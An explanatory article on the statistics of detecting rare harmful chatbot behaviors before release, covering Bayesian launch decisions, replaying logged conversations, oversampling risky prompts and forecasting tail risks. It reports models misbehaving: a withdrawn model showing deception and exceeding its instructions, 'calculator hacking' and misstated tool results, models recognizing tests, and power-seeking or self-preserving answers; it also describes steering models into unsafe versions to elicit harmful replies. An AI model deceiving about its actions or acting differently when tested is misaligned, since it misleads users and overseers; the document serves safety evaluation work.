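A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the company believed about the rate ratio before the test. It combines the prior with the new counts to get a posterior, the updated distribution. A natural prior comes from how much earlier releases changed the same behavior. If the log ratios of past releases follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, the posterior mean comes from the earlier formula for pooling behaviors, with μ set to zero. If s is the standard error of the new log ratio, then

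posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/τ² + 1/s²)

Suppose τ is 0.3, so 95% of past releases changed the rate by a factor between 0.56 and 1.8. For 10 cases against 13, the posterior mean of the log ratio is 0.262 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.177) = 0.088, or a ratio of 1.09. The 95% interval for the ratio narrows to 0.68 to 1.76. This prior is as informative as a test with 22 cases in each arm, about twice as informative as the actual test.

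The table compares this prior with a wider one (τ = 0.7) and a flat one, which treats all log ratios as equally likely. Extra cases are daily counts at 100 million conversations a day, averaged over the posterior.

| Prior | Chance of a rise above 1.5 times, before the test | The same chance after 10 cases against 13 | Expected extra cases after 10 against 13 | Expected extra cases after 1,000 against 1,300 |
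|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (τ = 0.3) | 9% | 10% | 1,300 | 2,900 |
| Wide (τ = 0.7) | 28% | 28% | 2,900 | 3,000 |
| Flat | not defined | 37% | 4,200 | 3,000 |

The company's conclusion about a large rise depends mostly on its prior when the test has 23 cases in total, and hardly at all when it has 2,300.

The published ChatGPT rates suggest that the narrow prior is too optimistic. It gives a 9% chance that a rate rises by a factor of more than 1.5, but four of the eight rates given earlier rose that much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These rates overstate how much the models themselves changed, because they come from different months and some are based on few cases, but the prior still fits them poorly.

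Building a good prior is hard for any company. According to *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing*, it sometimes takes more than 200 representative past experiments. In Spotify's simulations, a prior built only from successful experiments, or from a mixture of unrelated programs, gave worse estimates than an ordinary sequential test. A flat prior avoids this problem but only reproduces the ordinary analysis in Bayesian terms. A chatbot maker with a dozen major releases has far fewer than 200 experiments to use, and the early ones may not be representative if its training methods have changed.

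Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, built priors from past supply-chain experiments at Amazon and could adjust how strongly those priors affected new results. When they assumed that all past experiments shared one true effect, the estimates shrank almost to zero. They considered this unreasonable because every policy is at least slightly different. A moderate setting left the estimates similar but narrowed the intervals.

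Their method then turns the posterior into a decision. The company gives each metric a weight for how much it is worth relative to the others, and launches if the expected loss from launching is smaller than from rolling back. A metric with a very large weight works as a guardrail. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) had proposed a related approach, which uses past tests to choose the evidence needed for a launch instead of an arbitrary p-value.

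For the 10-against-13 result, suppose that the new version also gives better answers in 500,000 conversations a day, and that the company thinks one dangerous conversation does as much harm as 200 better answers do good. With the narrow prior, the expected harm is 1,300 × 200 = 260,000, which is less than the benefit of 500,000, so the company launches. With the wide prior, the expected harm is 580,000, so it doesn't. Because the data are the same in both cases, the company can see that the disagreement is about the prior.

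Alcain and colleagues use a simpler rule that counts only possible harm, with no credit for possible improvement. If d is the measured rise in the rate and s its standard error, the expected harm under a flat prior is

s × φ(d/s) + d × Φ(d/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. This equals the chance that the new version is worse, multiplied by the average rise if it is. When the two arms have equal counts, d is zero and the expected harm is about 0.4 × s. With 10 cases in each arm of 100,000 conversations, that is 1.8 extra cases per 100,000, or 1,800 a day in the example. With 1,000 cases in each arm of ten million, it is 180 a day. A noisy null result therefore counts against the new version.

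Researchers at Meta compared the rule with an expert committee's decisions on 17 experiments. With a suitable threshold, the rule matched all 14 launches and all three rejections. When they set the threshold for each experiment using only the other 16, the rule still matched every launch but only two of the three rejections. This is weak evidence because there were only three rejections and the probability of harm alone did equally well. The formula also assumes a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for ten cases.

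### Exposing users in order to learn

Every conversation in the treatment arm exposes someone to a version that may be worse. If the new version doubles the rate of bad conversations from one to two in 10,000, a treatment arm of 955,000 conversations will contain about 95 extra bad ones. A full launch at 100 million conversations a day would cause that many in under 15 minutes.

A smaller test exposes fewer users to the new version but can increase the total harm. Suppose the new version doubles the rate, and the company launches it whenever the test finds no significant difference. A test with 100,000 conversations in the treatment arm causes 10 extra cases and misses the change 55% of the time, which leads to an average of 5,500 extra cases on the first day after the decision. With 235,000 conversations in that arm, the test causes 24 extra cases but misses the change only 20% of the time,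 which lowers the first-day average to 2,000. The larger test therefore prevents about 3,500 cases on the first day, on average, while causing 14 more during the test.

This reasoning assumes that bad conversations are interchangeable and that harming a few users to protect many is acceptable. Both assumptions are hard to defend when a single case could contribute to a death. The coin-flip test needs at least six cases in one arm and none in the other to give a significant result, and most of the stopping rules described earlier also need several cases. No company could justify letting a chatbot give suicide instructions to five more people because the first case was not statistically significant. A company could exclude users who have shown signs of crisis from the treatment arm, but then the test would provide little evidence about the people most at risk.

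Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that testing a looser refusal policy means intentionally answering risky prompts that the chatbot would otherwise refuse. Kireyev instead uses the randomness in existing conversations, where the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 model-dataset combinations with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points.

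The method assumes that nothing beyond the prompt's content and its risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next step. One model's refusals seemed to lead users to send more messages, which Kireyev attributes to users retrying the request. The same design could estimate how users respond to other traits of a reply, such as hedging, without assigning anyone to a riskier version. It can't estimate how often an unreleased version will behave badly, because the logs contain none of its replies.

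### Acting on single incidents and expert judgment

A single case of a behavior can be strong evidence that the new version produces it more often, if the old version almost never does. If the old rate is one in ten million conversations and the new version hasn't changed it, a treatment arm of 100,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of containing a case. If the old rate is five in 100,000, the arm should contain about five cases even without a change, so a single case is no evidence of an increase. Reading the transcript can also reveal a cause that counting cases would not, such as a safety instruction missing from the system prompt.

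Altman and Bland argue that doctors can usually wait for positive evidence before adopting a treatment, but that a lack of evidence is a weaker excuse for inaction when public health is at stake. They add that the need to look for evidence grows with the seriousness of the possible effect and the number of people exposed. Both are high for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

After April 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results are good. The company also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model they know is unfinished and comment on it.

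The objection is that such signals are noisy. Reviewers who look for many kinds of misbehavior will often find one by chance, just as tests of many behaviors often raise false alarms. Expert impressions can mislead too. OpenAI's account describes one bad update that felt "slightly off" to some testers, but gives no count of harmless updates that felt the same way. In an invented example, if testers objected to 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, and one update in ten were bad, about 70% of their objections would be to good updates.

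Judgments can also be biased. Testers who know which version is new may expect it to be worse or hope it is better, and people who built it have a stake in the launch. OpenAI describes its spot checks as partly a matter of taste. Because alpha testers volunteer, they may enjoy traits that other users would dislike or find harmful.

A vague warning is therefore most useful when it leads to a measurement. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions. The decision rested partly on two evaluations, so OpenAI could act without first counting harm among the public. The model had done worse than its predecessor in both, on staying within its authorized scope and on reporting its own actions, according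 to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Some incidents are serious enough to act on without waiting for an evaluation. The company can list these before the test to avoid arguing about the threshold when a launch is at stake. For milder concerns, testers can try both versions without knowing which is which and write down what they expect to go wrong. Comparing those predictions with what happens after each launch would gradually show how reliable the testers' concerns are.

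## Replaying logged conversations and oversampling risky ones

A live test has to wait for rare behaviors to occur, and real users receive the bad replies. A company can instead replay conversations from its logs. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, has both versions of the chatbot write the next reply, and labels the replies. No user sees them, so the company can generate as many as it can label. It can also pick conversations in which bad replies are likely, which yields more bad replies for the same amount of labeling.

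### Two versions, the same conversations

In a live test, one arm may by chance get more of the messages that invite bad replies. In a replay, both versions answer the same messages. Let a be the chance that the old version replies badly to a given conversation, and b the chance that the new version does. If each version writes k replies to each of n independent conversations, the variance of the measured difference in rates is

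[ Var(b − a) + (mean of a(1 − a) + mean of b(1 − b)) / k ] / n

The first term measures how much the effect of the change varies between conversations. The second comes from the randomness of the replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way and points out that extra replies reduce only the random part. Reducing the first term's contribution requires more conversations.

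Suppose 0.1% of conversations are risky. The old version replies badly to these 10% of the time and the new version 20% of the time, and neither replies badly to the rest. The overall rate of bad replies then doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The table shows what a replay needs to detect this increase with 80% power.

| Replies per conversation from each version | Logged conversations | Replies to label per version |
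|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,000 | 204,000 |
| 10 | 27,500 | 275,000 |
| 100 | 9,800 | 980,000 |

With one reply each, pairing needs only 13% fewer conversations than the 235,000 per arm of a live test. Repeated replies greatly reduce the number of conversations but increase the labeling, because most of the labeled replies come from conversations that never go wrong. A company with plenty of logs should therefore replay more conversations once each. Repeating replies makes more sense when suitable conversations are scarce. The estimate in the last row is rough, since 9,800 conversations would include only about ten risky ones.

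Both techniques help more on ordinary benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a significant difference between a typical pair of models only if their scores differ by about 11 percentage points. Pairing and averaging over many answers lower this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

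Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how varied its replies are) because this changes the behavior being measured. In the example, a version that replies badly 10% of the time might never do so at the lowest temperature, so the test would miss a problem that users encounter.

### Counting only the disagreements

When each version replies once to each conversation, the standard analysis is McNemar's test. It uses only the discordant pairs, the conversations where exactly one version replied badly. If the versions are equally safe, each is equally likely to have given the bad reply in a discordant pair, so the p-value comes from the same coin-flip calculation as in a live test with equal arms.

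*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. The new method solves eight that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved, and the two agree on the other 11. The test ignores those 11 and asks how often nine coin flips would split at least as unevenly as eight to one, which gives a p-value of 0.039. For larger counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation. If x and y are the two kinds of discordant pair, the statistic is

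(|x − y| − 1)² / (x + y)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the replay of 204,000 conversations, only the old version should fail in about 16, only the new one in about 37, and both in about four. The statistic is then 20²/53 = 7.5.

Pairing helps so little here because leaving out four conversations barely changes the result. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the test to compare two language models, attributes the test's extra power to controlling for the difficulty of each item. That control helps more if the versions reliably fail on the same conversations. Suppose the old version always failed on the same 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the new version failed on those and on another 1 in 10,000. Every discordant pair would then count against the new version, and 79,000 conversations would be enough.

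### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues ran the largest published test of replay, and the ChatGPT rates in the earlier calculations come from their study. They took about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and used conversations with one model to forecast how often the next would show each of 20 behaviors. After each release, they applied the same automated graders to real traffic and compared the results with the forecasts.

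The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed them before looking at that model's real rates. However, they revised the forecasts after the release to make the replay more realistic. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, such a forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns.

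| Behavior in the chatbot's reply | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content about protected groups | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Praise or assistance for extremist causes | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

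Replay predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate and violence. In the 13 cases where the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

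In five of the 13 cases, replay was right and the hard prompts were wrong. The reverse never happened, but with so few cases, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.063. Three of the five cases were about extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the hard prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, although the real rate had risen or fallen at least 2.5-fold each time.

On average, replay scored no better than a forecast that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66), though it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was often nearly right, while replay added errors of its own. Replay was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. It is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring small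 ones.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay-based forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so a company relying on the forecast would have expected a large improvement, when the rate actually tripled.

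To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real traffic a second time. Any difference from the real rate had to come from chance or from the test environment, such as tools that behave differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how the replay generated its replies.

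A company comparing two versions can reduce this problem by replaying both in the same environment, instead of comparing a replay of the new version with the old version's real traffic. If the environment halves the rate for both versions, the ratio between the rates stays the same. The researchers compared two replay rates in this way to predict whether a behavior would become more or less common. Replaying both versions doesn't help if the environment affects only one of them, for example because only that version has learned to misuse a tool.

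### Behaviors too rare for a replay

Williams and colleagues also searched for misbehavior that nobody had listed in advance. As explained earlier, their audit of 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's real traffic could reliably find a new behavior only at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 or more, which means at least 20 expected cases. The 20 comes from the Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number of cases, the chance that fewer than the required ten appear is about

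e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

This falls to the 0.5% allowed for each behavior when λ is 20. With only 200,000 conversations, the limit would be 10 per 100,000, which is above the rates measured for unsafe self-harm assistance and for reinforcing delusions. If a single example were enough to identify a new behavior in the audit, 5.3 expected cases would be enough, and the limit for 700,000 conversations would drop to 0.8 per 100,000.

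The audit found no new misbehavior in GPT-5.4's traffic. Applied retrospectively to a replay of GPT-5.1, it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of that model, the first to show the behavior. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because calculator hacking is only one behavior and a fairly common one. OpenAI doesn't expect replays of this size to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

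Replays have an advantage over artificial tests because a model may recognize an artificial test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation.

Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model must not send real emails or delete real files. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had access to information including the original session, the code and past tool results, a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

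### Public conversations for outside auditors

Auditors outside a company usually can't see its logs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. The average forecast based on WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly showed which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

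*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a fuller analysis of five OpenAI models, in which 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but far too imprecise to detect a doubling. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, even though the old chats contained no examples of it.

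Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold across the categories of misaligned behavior, although it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse. Errors were largest for behaviors connected with tools and long tasks, at about 37 times those in the other categories. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

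Researchers can also use WildChat to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this means that ordinary chats reveal serious problems or that both rankings mostly reflect how good a model is in general.

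### Oversampling risky conversations

Most conversations in a uniform sample have almost no chance of producing a bad reply. A company can divide its logs into groups by risk, replay a larger share of the risky group, and weight each group's results by its share of real traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

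Suppose a company has a million logged conversations, and a screening classifier marks 10,000 of them (1%) as risky. If the old version answered all million, it would give 100 bad replies, 90 of them in the risky group. The company replays 5,000 risky conversations and 45,000 ordinary ones, and finds 45 bad replies in the risky group and none in the other. The raw rate is 45/50,000, or 90 per 100,000, nine times the true rate. Weighting the groups gives

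0.01 × 45/5,000 + 0.99 × 0/45,000 = 9 per 100,000

which is close to the true rate of 10. The estimate is a little low because the ordinary sample happened to contain none of the few bad replies in that group. One such reply would have added 2.2 per 100,000 to the estimate, as much as 11 bad replies in the risky group. Cases that the screening misses therefore cause most of the uncertainty.

For each version, the variance of the weighted rate is the sum over the groups of

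(share of traffic)² × p(1 − p) / (conversations replayed)

where p is the version's rate in that group. The best plan replays each group in proportion to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The next table shows the resulting sample for detecting a doubling in both groups, from one in 10,000 overall, if the screening marks 1% of conversations as risky. It leaves out the small gain from pairing.

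| Share of cases outside the risky group | Conversations to replay | Risky | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 | 2,300 | 0 |
| 10% | 39,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 141,000 | 13,000 | 128,000 |
| No screening | 235,000 | | |

Perfect screening reduces the work a hundredfold, but screening that misses a tenth of the cases loses most of that gain. The second row is only a rough guide, because the two versions combined would produce about one bad reply on 30,000 ordinary conversations.

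Replaying only the risky group gives the right rate ratio if the screening misses the same share of bad replies for both versions, but it can miss new failures elsewhere. Suppose the old version gives 90 bad replies in the risky group and 10 in the ordinary group, while the new version gives 90 and 110. The overall rate has doubled, but a replay of the risky group shows no change. A sample of 45,000 ordinary conversations would contain about five bad replies from the new version, which is usually too few for a significant result but enough to alert anyone who reads them.

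The screening should use only what comes before the reply that the company will regenerate. If the company picks conversations because the old version's reply was bad, any new version will look better. Suppose the old version replies badly to certain messages 10% of the time. All the logged replies picked this way are bad, but an identical copy of the model would fail on the same messages only 10% of the time, so the failure rate would appear to fall from 100% to 10%. Regenerating replies from both versions removes this false improvement, but the sample would still overrepresent the old version's weaknesses relative to any new ones.

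### Deliberately hard test sets

Many safety evaluations oversample risky conversations without reweighting the results. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluations each used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. On the mental health set, an automated grader found that 92% of the updated GPT-5 model's replies complied with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Converting them into production rates would require knowing how often each kind of conversation occurs.

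Changes are much easier to detect on hard test sets. On the suicide and self-harm set, the share of bad replies fell from 23% to 9%, and about 100 conversations per version would be enough to detect that drop. The relative improvement on such a set can differ from the improvement in real traffic, as OpenAI's estimates show.

| Topic | Compliance on the hard set, before and after | Fall in bad replies on the hard set | Estimated fall in real traffic |
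|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% |

For two of the three topics, the hard set exaggerated the improvement. One possible reason is that developers work on the failures they find in testing, so a model improves more on those conversations than on others. The traffic estimates are also uncertain because the behaviors are rare. A hard set is still good for checking whether a new version has become much worse at something, provided the company doesn't mistake an 8% failure rate on that set for the rate its users experience.

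### Forecasting the worst prompts

A single reply to a prompt is either bad or not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behavior when it answers that prompt. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in a small test, yet it is far riskier than one with a probability of one in a billion. If a chatbot answers n prompts once each, the chance of at least one bad reply is

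1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

A company will eventually receive riskier prompts than any in its test, and Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

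Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-riskiest has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by another third. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%.

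Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They also forecast fairly accurately how often models with different system prompts would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

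A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while a large chatbot receives billions of prompts. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, an assumption that fails if people adapt their attacks to the model. Accuracy to within a factor of ten is too coarse for comparing two versions whose rates differ by a factor of two. The forecast is better suited to judging whether a dangerous reply is likely to occur at all after a launch.

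Measuring a tiny elicitation probability takes thousands of replies, so Jones and colleagues usually calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. That calculation misses every other way of giving the same instructions.

### Making rare replies common

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) directly measured the chance of any harmful reply. They first showed that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most predictable reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

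To avoid sampling so many replies, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, draw replies from this unsafe version, and correct for the difference. With k replies, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum over the harmful replies of (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the real model gives it 0.01% of the time. Each copy of the reply then counts as 0.01% / 10%, or 0.001, of a case. A sample of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version should contain about 100 copies, so the estimated rate for the real model is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

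The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply that the real model can. Otherwise the estimate will leave out some harmful replies, however many replies the company samples. Angell and colleagues guard against this by mixing the real model into the unsafe version. Harmful replies that are very unlikely in the mixture will still be missing from most samples, so the estimate will usually be too low.

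The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), on 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer.

Angell and colleagues improve on Jones and colleagues mainly in measurement, by replacing the single hand-written sentence with any reply that a judge considers harmful. They also show that one prompt's result can depend heavily on its wording. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4, another open model, from about one in a million to 19%. They extended their forecasts less far than Jones and colleagues did, using 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, a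 group little more than twice as large.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company has for its own models but outsiders often don't. The experiments covered only single replies from fairly small models that don't reason before answering. The prompts were likely to cause trouble, so the results are probabilities for those prompts, not rates in ordinary traffic.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, reduce the number of replies needed even further by blending a model with a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this method matched ordinary sampling at identifying which requests would eventually succeed, with up to 30 times fewer replies, and outperformed importance sampling. The trend was roughly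 a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but this isn't guaranteed for other models.

These methods need a realistic set of prompts for their results to apply to users. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead generate artificial prompts and search in stages, each time starting from the prompts with the most extreme replies so far. If, at each of four stages, a tenth of the prompts pass, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and the researchers used it to study extremely long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

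### What only a live test shows

A replay ends with the chatbot's next reply, so it can't show whether the user then pushes back, follows the advice, closes the app or returns every night. A second language model could simulate the user's replies, but the result would depend on how realistically it simulated someone in a crisis. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

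Users may also bring different requests to a new version. If it gives better emotional support, more people may come to it for that, and the old logs will contain too few of those conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, such changes in users' messages caused smaller errors than the test environment did, but those two models were similar. Williams and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for a model with very different abilities.

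Harm that builds over many turns is the hardest to detect by replaying logs, because the old version wrote the chatbot's side of every logged conversation. Suppose 1,000 users mention a delusion. The old version's early replies lead 20 of them deeper into it, and the new version's would lead 200. Once a user is deeper in the delusion, either version gives a bad reply half the time. Replaying the later messages from the 20 logged conversations would produce about ten bad replies from each version. A live test with 1,000 such users per arm would produce about ten in the control arm and 100 in the treatment arm. The replay could reveal this difference only if the company also replayed the early messages and its classifier recognized the subtler replies that started the problem.

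The failed forecast for emotional reliance would fit this pattern. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4's rate would be slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, but it was 2.5 times as high. Williams and colleagues don't give a specific cause for the error, which a flaw in the test environment could also explain.
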